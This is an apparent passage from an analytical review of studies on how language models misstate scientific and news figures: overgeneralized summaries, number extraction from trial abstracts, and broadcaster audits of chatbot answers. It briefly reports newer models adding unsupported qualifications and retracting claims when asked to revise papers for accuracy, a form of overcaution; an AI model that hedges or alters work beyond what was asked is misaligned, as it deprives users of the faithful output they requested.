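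The paper describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but the ratio of probabilities depends on how often the expert summaries generalized. If 20% did, the models' rate would be about 55%, or 2.7 times as high. If 40% did, the models' rate would be 76%, or 1.9 times as high.

The 4.85 is also an average of very different results. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4, tested three times on the same articles, had odds ratios of 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5. Versions of GPT-4 wrote four of the six sets of summaries, so they dominate the average. The researchers did not test Claude on full articles.

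### Temperature and requests for accuracy

At temperature 0, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. The paper words this as "76% less likely", which again treats odds as probabilities. If half of the summaries generalized at 0.7, 76% lower odds would reduce the share to about 19%, a fall of 61%.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature on this evidence, but a later study gives a reason against it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models changed how certain a claim sounded when they rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. Shifts in certainty were 9% to 20% more common at temperature 0 than at the usual setting, and most of the additional shifts made claims sound more certain. The two results can both be right because certainty and scope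 are different properties, but a low temperature does not reliably preserve a source's caution.

In the 2025 test, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90). DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesize that the overall effect resembles what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then cannot avoid it.

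The accuracy prompt could have raised the rate of generalized summaries just by making summaries longer, because a summary counts as generalized if it contains even one generalized claim. The regression did not adjust for length.

Newer models can become too cautious when given a similar request. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all added qualifications that the original paragraph did not support, but they added almost none when asked only to polish it. Astra also retracted some of the papers' claims. Two PhD students who checked the full papers judged most of the added qualifications redundant but most of the retractions justified. Revising a paper is a different task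 from summarizing one, so this does not overturn the 2025 result, but it is unsafe to assume that asking for accuracy still pushes models towards broader claims.

### How 73% became a general error rate

The 73% figure is for one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt on 100 medical abstracts. In its press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University wrote that "these large language models" produce inaccurate conclusions in "up to 73 per cent" of cases. "Up to" is literally correct, but the sentence omits the model and the prompt. It also replaces "broader than the original" with "inaccurate", although the researchers had not assessed whether the broader claims were true.

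News outlets reported the odds ratio as if it were a ratio of probabilities. Healthcare in Europe wrote that chatbots were "nearly five times more likely" than people to produce broad generalizations, repeating the paper's own wording. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". But the comparison with experts used 600 model summaries, none of them from Llama.

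PsyPost ran the headline that AI chatbots "often misrepresent scientific studies". Under the 2025 study's coding rules, that claim is itself a generic because it is in the present tense and its subject has no quantifier. The article did explain that the researchers had tested only a few prompts, mostly on medical research.

### Whether a change of tense distorts anything

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures wording and does not show that models exaggerate evidence. An abstract is short and deliberately cautious, so almost any interpretation will look like an error in comparison. Scientists go much further in their discussion sections. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, and that the study cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from an exaggeration.

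The paper's own counts strengthen this objection. For the older models, the headline measure is in effect a test of tense, because in every set of summaries the number counted as newly generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both figures are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. The counts also match for changes in the opposite direction.

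Such a test counts the bariatric surgery summary and the dulaglutide summary equally. The surgery summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the patients, the comparison and the attribution to the study. The dulaglutide summary dropped nearly everything that made the result specific. The test can also miss lost numbers, because a summary that omits every figure from an abstract already in the present tense does not raise the rate.

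Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizations can be justified and useful, and they do not judge which ones are. They argue that a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while a generic statement such as "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. A scientist may have avoided the broader wording because the evidence did not support it. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original text.

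In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a research conclusion affects how widely readers think it applies. They showed one-sentence conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 18 conclusions came in three versions: a generic, a past-tense statement and a hedged statement with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to everyone.

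Past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics across all groups, so tense has a modest effect on how broadly readers take a claim. The effect was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople. Hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower than generics.

That last result matters for the 2025 study because many of its "generalized" summaries were hedged. Four of the nine examples in the paper use "suggest" or "suggests", as in "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin". Readers may interpret such a sentence almost as narrowly as one in the past tense, but the study coded it the same way as an unhedged generic.

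ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower. When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, 6% of the human participants chose a bare generic and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often describing it as clear and confident, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests". These survey responses show only that ChatGPT-5 favors generics when asked, which fits the pattern in summaries but does not explain it.

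Some evidence contradicts Grawitch's premise that abstracts are especially cautious. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of eight journals, but the sections were similar in the humanities and social science journals.

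If that holds more widely, a summary can match its abstract and still sound more certain than the paper's own discussion. But a discussion can make broad claims cautiously, speculating about all patients while hedging every sentence, which would fit both Thelwall's ratings and Grawitch's description. Also, one model produced the ratings, all for papers from one publisher, MDPI, and no people checked them.

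### Broad claims in 2026 models

No one seems to have directly repeated the 2025 test on 2026 models. Related tests suggest that current models still overstate their sources, although the ranking of models has changed.

Belem and colleagues extended their test from sentences to 500 academic abstracts, which models paraphrased, simplified or summarized. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, depending on the model, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The five models were mostly small, and people had validated the judging method only for single sentences. Larger models also changed certainty when they rewrote single-sentence findings as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 did so for 46%, slightly more than its smallest version.

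When the researchers told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of altered news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes were about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it, so measuring only the average level of certainty would have revealed almost no problem.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports, which draw on several papers, with the documents the reports cited. An AI judge scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of questions about research, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. In 2025, Claude models had been the most faithful. The tasks differ, but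 the reversal is a reason not to rely on the 2025 advice to choose Claude for summaries.

Models can also overstate how much earlier research has covered. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six frontier systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the systems could not find in their searches. In ordinary answers, the systems made 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question fully or in all but one core part, and 34 of those claims were wrong. For instance, one cited study of privacy decisions had used different settings and much more information about each user than the question specified.

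The systems could usually judge a paper's scope correctly when asked about it directly, even when they had overstated it in an answer. When given each cited paper separately and asked how much of the question it answered, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims they had made. On a larger set of questions that Zyskind built by altering published ones, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

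## Figures taken from clinical trial abstracts

Models also extract numbers more accurately when the question is narrow, such as how many people took part in a trial. A trial's abstract is short and usually states this number, so the answer is easy to check against the text. Under these conditions, even small models have matched trained reviewers. Their accuracy falls when the source is longer, the figure needs more context, or they have to write a summary instead of filling in a field.

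### Extracting one number

In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models 1,020 abstracts of randomized rheumatology trials. Each model had to report the total number of people randomized, or "missing" if the abstract did not give it. The prompt defined the number, included five examples and required an explanation before the answer. Eight models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and all ten date from 2024 or earlier.

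Two reviewers did the same task independently, and a third settled disagreements. A fourth reviewer rechecked the 45 abstracts for which at least four models gave the same number and that number differed from the panel's, and judged the models' number correct for 18 of them. The corrected answers became the standard for scoring both people and models.

| Who extracted the number | Correct |
|---|---|
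| Human panel | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.78% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.59% |
| Ministral 8B | 96.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.98% |
| Single human reviewer | 94.55% |
| Phi-3 Small | 91.29% |
| Aya 8B | 89.49% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 77.65% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 72.25% |

Six of the ten models did better than a single reviewer. However, the standard is not fully independent of the models. The fourth reviewer could read the models' explanations, and any error that people and models shared would have stayed in the standard as the right answer.

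### Agreement among models

Courvoisier and colleagues also tried accepting a number only when enough of the small models gave exactly the same one. When four out of five had to agree, the accepted numbers were right 99.2% of the time (the median across all possible sets of five).

When the four models agreed, their accuracy was higher than the panel's 98.3%, but the denominators differ. The models agreed on only 89.9% of the 1,020 abstracts, which gives about 917 answers, roughly 7 of them wrong, and leaves 103 abstracts with no answer. The panel answered all of them, including the hard ones. The result therefore supports the division of labor that Courvoisier and colleagues propose, in which people handle the abstracts that models disagree on, but it does not show that models can replace the panel.

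Agreement between models is informative because they tend to make different mistakes, but they share some. For the 27 abstracts where the fourth reviewer agreed with the panel, at least four models gave the same wrong number.

### Missing totals and totals that need adding up

The 22 abstracts that gave no sample size tested whether the models would report a missing number. Flagging every abstract that at least three models labeled "missing" caught about 90% of the 22, and more than 90% of the flagged abstracts had no sample size. This is a good result, but it rests on few cases, and the prompt had explicitly offered "missing" as an answer.

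Other abstracts gave only the size of each group, so the reader had to add them up. The paper reports that on these abstracts, a single reviewer's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower, while individual models' accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower. The panel's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 97%, and the accuracy of answers that several models agreed on fell by less than one point.

The 23-point figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The panel's results imply that about 55% of the abstracts needed a calculation, since (99.9 − 98.3) ÷ (99.9 − 97) ≈ 0.55. If accuracy fell 23 points on those abstracts, a single reviewer's overall accuracy could be at most about 87%, but the paper reports 94.55%. People probably did lose more accuracy than models, but these figures allow a human drop of at most about 10 points.

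### A newsletter of trial summaries

In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newsletter that summarizes new trials for doctors in general internal medicine. Their software searched five leading medical journals for trials and passed each abstract to an OpenAI model, which wrote a short summary. A clinician reviewed every summary before publication. For most of the period from June 2023 to March 2025, the models were from the GPT-3.5 generation.

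To measure accuracy, one reviewer compared summaries of 96 randomly chosen abstracts with the originals. The researchers tested a bare prompt ("Summarize this abstract") and a detailed one that listed the information to include. Missing and incorrect details both counted as errors.

| Detail | Bare prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Trial phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
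| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

Sample size was the item most often missing or wrong with either prompt. Even with the detailed prompt, 14 of the 96 summaries omitted it or got it wrong. The paper does not report how many summaries had at least one fault. Its percentages imply about 35 faults in total, so between 14 and 35 summaries were affected, depending on how many had more than one fault. Four summaries also included information that was not in the abstract, but the paper does not specify what kind.

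Another reviewer later checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025, after the newsletter had switched to GPT-4o mini. The reviewer looked for fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statements in seven categories, and found one error in sample size, two in the comparison group and one in the primary outcome. Because this check did not count omissions as errors, its sample-size error rate of 3.3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14.6%.

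These results help explain why filling in a field is easier than writing a summary. If a model leaves a number out of a field, the gap is noticeable. When it writes a summary, it also has to decide which numbers to mention and how to describe them. The small models in the rheumatology study mostly gave the right sample size more than 90% of the time. The newsletter's summaries gave it correctly 85% of the time when the prompt listed the details to include, and 45% of the time when it did not. The comparison with the rheumatology study is loose because the models and abstracts differed, but the two newsletter prompts were tested on the same task.

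### Rewritten surgical abstracts

Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, used GPT-4o to fill gaps in the published abstracts of 651 surgical trials. The model wrote a 250-word and a 300-word version of each abstract. They instructed it to cite evidence, use only the source material, and not invent or infer methods or results. If the source lacked a detail, the model had to leave it out or use neutral wording.

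The researchers measured completeness on a 25-point scale based on CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting trials. The average score rose from 9.06 for the original abstracts to 16.46 for the 250-word versions and 17.12 for the 300-word versions. The 250-word versions earned 61.4% of the available points for the number of people randomized, up from 36.9%, and 79.6% for harms, up from 37.3%.

GPT-4o also did the scoring. On 20 test abstracts, its agreement with two experts was moderate to good (0.71, where 1 is perfect; 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.86). It may score some numbers too generously. Of the five abstracts used to develop the scoring scale, four received no points from the experts for the number of participants analyzed, but GPT-4o gave all four some credit.

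Experts inspected samples of the rewritten abstracts during development, but Abiola and colleagues state that they did not check the accuracy of the figures on a large scale. The scoring scale gives points for reporting a detail, so a wrong sample size can earn as many points as a correct one.

An audit would be especially useful because the paper is inconsistent about what GPT-4o received. In some places it says the model had the full text of each trial report, and in another it says the model had the original abstract, introduction and methods. If GPT-4o never saw the results sections, it is unclear where the extra information about harms came from.

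### Effect sizes and subgroup results

None of these three studies reports an error rate for effect sizes, confidence intervals or subgroup results. An effect size measures how much a treatment changed an outcome, such as the 10-percentage-point difference in the invented trial. A trial has one total sample size but may report dozens of effects, each for a particular outcome, group and time.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested three models on 58 full trial reports. The models correctly extracted 21% to 76% of the statistical results, depending on the model and prompt. The study has no separate rates for the effect sizes, confidence intervals, sample sizes and other figures in this category. Prompts tailored to the medical topic and its outcomes worked best.

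Across all types of data, 87.8% of the errors were missing entries and 10.3% were wrong values. Some of the wrong values came from the wrong group. For example, a model gave the share of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the treatment group (5%).

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, also found that most errors were omissions. They had three 2024 models extract outcomes, such as deaths, from 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Claude 3 Sonnet got 80.7% of the outcome entries right, ChatGPT-4o 64.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 27.8%. When the researchers repeated the task weeks later, only 45% to 66% of each model's outcome entries stayed the same.

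An omitted result is harder to spot in a summary than in a data table, where it leaves an empty cell.

Other studies report much better results. In a 2025 test on ten trial reports, *AI-driven evidence synthesis* found that Claude extracted 94.77% of 1,873 items correctly, including at least 95% of those about outcomes and data. The main errors were in participant numbers, particularly the number excluded before randomization. *LUMEN* (2026), which automates whole systematic reviews, compared selected pooled results with published ones. All pointed in the same direction as the published results, and in one medical area the hazard ratios (a measure of how quickly events occur in one group relative to another) were within 1% of the published values. Pooled results can still hide errors in the figures for individual trials, especially when those errors cancel out.

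The worst result with a recent model concerns subgroups. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract results from one trial, IPSOS, for patients grouped by their level of the protein PD-L1. In a single pass, the model got only 2 of the 12 rows right, making at least one error in 8 and omitting the other 2. The same model got every row right when the researchers split the work among several agents, some of which first searched for the treatments, subgroups and outcomes. The researchers chose this one example to show why a single pass fails, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

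*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) measured the same difficulty by asking models for one more piece of context at a time. It tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 studies of statistical associations, not treatment trials. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of correct entries that a model finds with the share of its entries that are correct.

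| What the model had to extract | Score |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Two associated variables | 0.26 |
| The variables and the statistical method | 0.21 |
| The variables, method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The zero is doubtful because it contradicts the paper's error analysis, which reports that models found 45% of these complete records in papers with few results. According to the same analysis, 21.6% of the false entries in the two hardest tasks named a real pair of variables but attached the wrong method, effect size or condition. These are context mismatches, the most common type of error in the 2024 count of annual-report summaries.

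### Summaries of trial results

Two studies from 2026 tested free-form summaries. One of them, *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, rated ten model-written scientific summaries of prostate cancer research as 88.9% faithful, compared with 61.6% for plain-language summaries written by experts. The two sets covered different papers for different readers, so the comparison does not show that models summarize better than experts. The 88.9% figure includes all kinds of facts, not just numbers.

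*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) gave numbers their own score. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The source for each trial was a short registry record that included the results, and the prompt prohibited adding anything else. One person scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

The average score for numerical results, including effect sizes and percentages, was 2.29. The paper does not convert this into an error rate, but the average implies a range for it. The 51 summaries lost about 36 points in total, and each flawed summary lost one or two points, so between 18 and 36 summaries (35% to 71%) had at least a minor numerical flaw.

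The summaries did better on statements about significance and confidence intervals, averaging 2.73, which means that 7 to 14 of the 51 had a flaw. They did much worse on claims that went beyond the trial data, which would include the widened medical conclusions discussed earlier. The average there was 1.55, so at least 37 summaries contained such a claim.

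## Figures in chatbot answers about the news

In most of the tests so far, the model received the document it had to summarize. A chatbot that answers a question about the news usually has to find its own sources first, and the figures in them may be out of date. An answer can therefore reproduce an article's number exactly and still be wrong.

In 2025, public broadcasters published two large tests of chatbot answers about the news. Both rated whole answers and grouped numbers with names, dates and descriptions of events, so neither gives an error rate for figures alone. However, they describe individual cases in enough detail to show how a figure went wrong. They also counted altered quotations, which readers can check against a source as strictly as numbers.

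### The BBC's test

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. The BBC normally blocks them from its website, but it lifted the block for the test and asked them to use BBC News articles where possible. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists rated the answers in seven areas, including accuracy, sources and impartiality. The BBC's Pete Archer said all the reviewers were experts in the topics of the questions (Owen, 2025).

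The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, but that share includes missing context, slanted wording and poor sourcing. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, which Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) describes as incorrect statements, numbers and dates. The share that introduced a wrong number is therefore at most 19%.

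Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, lists some of the numerical errors. Copilot misstated the number of prisoners released under the UK's early release program by a factor of three. It also gave the wrong market share for Google's Chrome browser and the wrong year for the singer Liam Payne's death. Perplexity gave wrong dates relating to the broadcaster Michael Mosley's death. Copilot's prisoner count could be a value error, or a real count from a different stage of the program, which would make it a context mismatch.

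Another of the BBC's examples is clearly a scope error. ChatGPT and Perplexity told users that a rise in the energy price cap applied across the UK. The cap does not cover Northern Ireland, and the BBC articles the assistants cited made this clear.

### The test by 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues in each of five areas: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing.

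Summaries of the study often mention more than 3,000 answers. That total includes extra questions that broadcasters added about their own countries. The headline rates come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions:

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

The accuracy rating mainly measures truth, since journalists rated how factually accurate an answer was. The sourcing rating is closer to a measure of faithfulness because it was based on whether the cited source supported the claims. It is still a poor measure of distorted figures, since an answer with correct numbers but no links could also fail.

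Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant sourcing issue would fall from 31% to about 18%, and the share with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%. Accuracy issues varied little, affecting between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers.

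### Right digits, wrong date or place

The broadcasters also published a guide to the errors they found, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Several of its examples involve numbers.

| Assistant | In the answer | What was correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe" | Seven in the UK alone |
| Perplexity | Vladimir Putin has been president for 25 years | He had been in power for about 25 years, but was prime minister for four of them |
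| Copilot | NATO has 30 members | It had 32 after Sweden joined in 2024 |
| Copilot | In June 2025: the NASA astronauts stuck in space should return in February | They had already returned |

The bird flu answer contains a scope error. Widening a count is worse than widening a percentage, because a percentage might still hold for the larger group. If the UK alone had seven cases, the UK and Europe together could have seven only if the rest of Europe had none. Perplexity's answer about Putin contains a context mismatch. The journalist who reviewed it suspected that the assistant had taken the 25 years from a source about how long he had ruled.

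Copilot's NATO answer is harder to classify. It cited a Canadian news story from 2023, and the EBU describes the citation as accurate. But "has" in a news story means "has on the day of publication", so repeating the sentence two years later changes the claim even if every word is the same. News articles rarely state the period beside each figure because the date at the top supplies it. An assistant that omits the date therefore also omits the period the figures apply to.

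Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the study. When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it responded that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 article. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The clearest evidence about numbers comes from two of the 30 questions, both of which ask "how many" and received about 90 answers each. Journalists found a significant issue other than sourcing in 9% of the answers to "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" and in 47% of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some of the earthquake answers may have failed for reasons other than the death toll, but the gap is too large to be chance. The number of host countries stays fixed, while news stories about the earthquake gave different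 tolls on different days.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times. In an answer about a disaster, this could pair Monday's death toll with Thursday's injury count, even though each figure matches its own article. A careful answer would give the date of the toll or say that the current toll is unknown. Across all 3,113 questions, including the extra ones, the assistants refused to answer only 17.

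### Altered quotations

Both studies checked whether quotations matched the source, but their results, 13% in the first and 12% in the second, measure different things.

In the first study, the BBC found eight quotations that assistants had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. Tobitt explains that the 13% figure is those eight quotations divided by the 62 answers that quoted the BBC. Advanced Television instead reported that 13% "of the quotes" were faulty. The 62 answers probably contained more than 62 quotations, in which case the share of faulty quotations was lower. The share of answers affected could also be lower, because one answer may have had several faulty quotations. Even if all eight came from different answers, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 7% to 23%.

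The second study based all its percentages on the number of answers. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% of 290 answers for Gemini and 4% of 190 for Copilot. This measure also counts quotations with the right words but the wrong speaker. For example, ChatGPT attributed a description of the Ukraine minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky when it came from his economy minister. The similar percentages in the two studies are therefore not evidence that quotation accuracy stayed the same.

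In one case, an assistant changed the wording of a quotation but kept the number. A union leader in Birmingham had told the BBC that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". A check of the figure alone would have missed the change. The answer also contained two quotations, attributed to the union and the city council, that reviewers could not find anywhere.

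Other changes altered the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation" in Türkiye's case. Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet", which turns a statement of policy into a finding about the country. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's reviewer, he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT probably extended the quotation marks from one word to three. Systems that force exact quotation are meant to prevent such changes.

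### Whether the assistants improved

The share of BBC-rated answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first study to 37% of 237 in the second. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU compares only the BBC-rated answers because the other broadcasters did not take part in the first study.

If the answers are treated as independent, the overall fall of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall in accuracy problems is less certain, because its interval of about −1 to 13 points includes no change. Four assistants answered each question, so the answers are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

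Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose error rate fell from 46% to 25%. Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, so its lack of progress is unsurprising. The rounds are harder to compare because the first used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. The questions also differed, and an easier set could lower the error rate even if the assistants had not changed.

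### Journalists as judges of their own work

The reviewers knew the stories well, and in many cases their own organization had published the source, which helped them notice errors that an outsider might miss. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, for example, objected when ChatGPT reported that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". A model or a hired annotator could easily have treated the two words as synonyms.

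The same familiarity may have made the journalists strict. One BBC reviewer flagged an answer about a quashed murder conviction because it said a new police investigation began after the acquittal, when it actually began during the appeal. The reviewer commented that the mistake would lead to an editorial complaint. The answer was wrong, but the toolkit defines a "significant" error as one that could materially mislead the user, which leaves room for judgment about whether this one qualifies.

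The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants use their journalism and may draw readers away from their websites. In its press release about the study, the EBU (2025) called for independent monitoring of assistants and said that it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Anyone can check individual errors, such as a wrong number of NATO members, but the percentages are best read as the judgments of demanding raters with a stake in the result. The studies also did not rate human-written answers in the same way, so they do not show how far the assistants fell short of what a journalist would produce in a few minutes.

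The prompts may have caused some of the errors. Asking an assistant to use one broadcaster's reporting limits its sources, even when that broadcaster has published little on the subject. Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, there had been no salute. Without the request to use that broadcaster, it would probably not have given this answer.

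Because the studies tested finished products, they also cannot separate the model's errors from those of the software around it. A wrong NATO figure may come from a search that returned an old article, a model that ignored the article's date, or both. The results show what users received, which matters more to a reader than the cause of an error, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a model miscopies a number in the text it was given.

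### Answers from supplied documents

A test without the search step produced a very different mix of errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, the small study mentioned earlier for its clustered hallucinations, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on court papers, news articles and academic work about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The tools answered five questions using 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

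One of the researchers compared every sentence with the documents. Hallucinations affected 30% of the answers. In most of these hallucinations, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis or presented an opinion as fact, rather than inventing numbers. One answer, for example, stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers as fact.

The study's results section has a numerical slip of its own. It reports hallucinations in 4 of 10 Gemini answers and 6 of 15 ChatGPT answers, although the description of the method gives ChatGPT 10 answers, because it could not accept all 300 documents. The two labels seem to have been swapped. Five hallucinations made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36. With 6 faulty answers from Gemini and 4 from ChatGPT, the published averages per faulty answer also give 36:

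(6 × 4) + (4 × 1.5) + (2 × 3) = 36

The last term is for NotebookLM. With the labels as printed, the total would be only 31. The swap does not affect the rates, which are 40% for both tools. NotebookLM's rate was lower, at 13% (2 of 15 answers), but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance.

The paper states its finding about numbers more strongly in the discussion than in the abstract. The abstract says that "most" errors did not involve invented entities or numbers, while the discussion says that the models "didn't invent entities or misstate numbers." The researchers also advise journalists that facts and entities are likely to be accurate. Yet the results mention several invented quotations and one acronym that a tool spelled out wrongly.

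The study also does not report how many numbers the answers contained. Most of its questions were about legal and political arguments, which can be summarized with hardly any figures. If the answers included only a few dozen numbers, even an error rate of roughly one in 20, as in the 2024 count of annual-report summaries, would have produced only one or two mistakes. The result is good evidence that lost attribution is common in this kind of work, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that models handle numbers well.

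A summary can also distort a number by leaving out who reported it. A government and an aid agency may publish different death tolls for the same event, and a summary that states one of them as fact does this.

### Evidence from 2026

The broadcasters do not seem to have repeated their study in 2026. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's July 2026 call for rules on AI-generated news, still cited the 45% from October 2025. The assistants behind that figure ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so it should not be used as a current error rate.

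In a newer test, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The broadcasters' figure was only 20%, but the difference doesn't show that assistants have become less accurate, because Forum AI's figure covers one topic and counts any factual error, while the broadcasters covered many topics and counted only significant issues.

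The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked chatbots the same questions every day. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it collected answers for ten weeks and manually annotated repeated responses to 22 questions. It scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

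Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave answers that didn't reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These 2026 models showed the same two weaknesses seen in the NATO and energy price cap answers. Full Fact's factuality score, like the broadcasters' accuracy rating, covers all kinds of claims, not just numbers.

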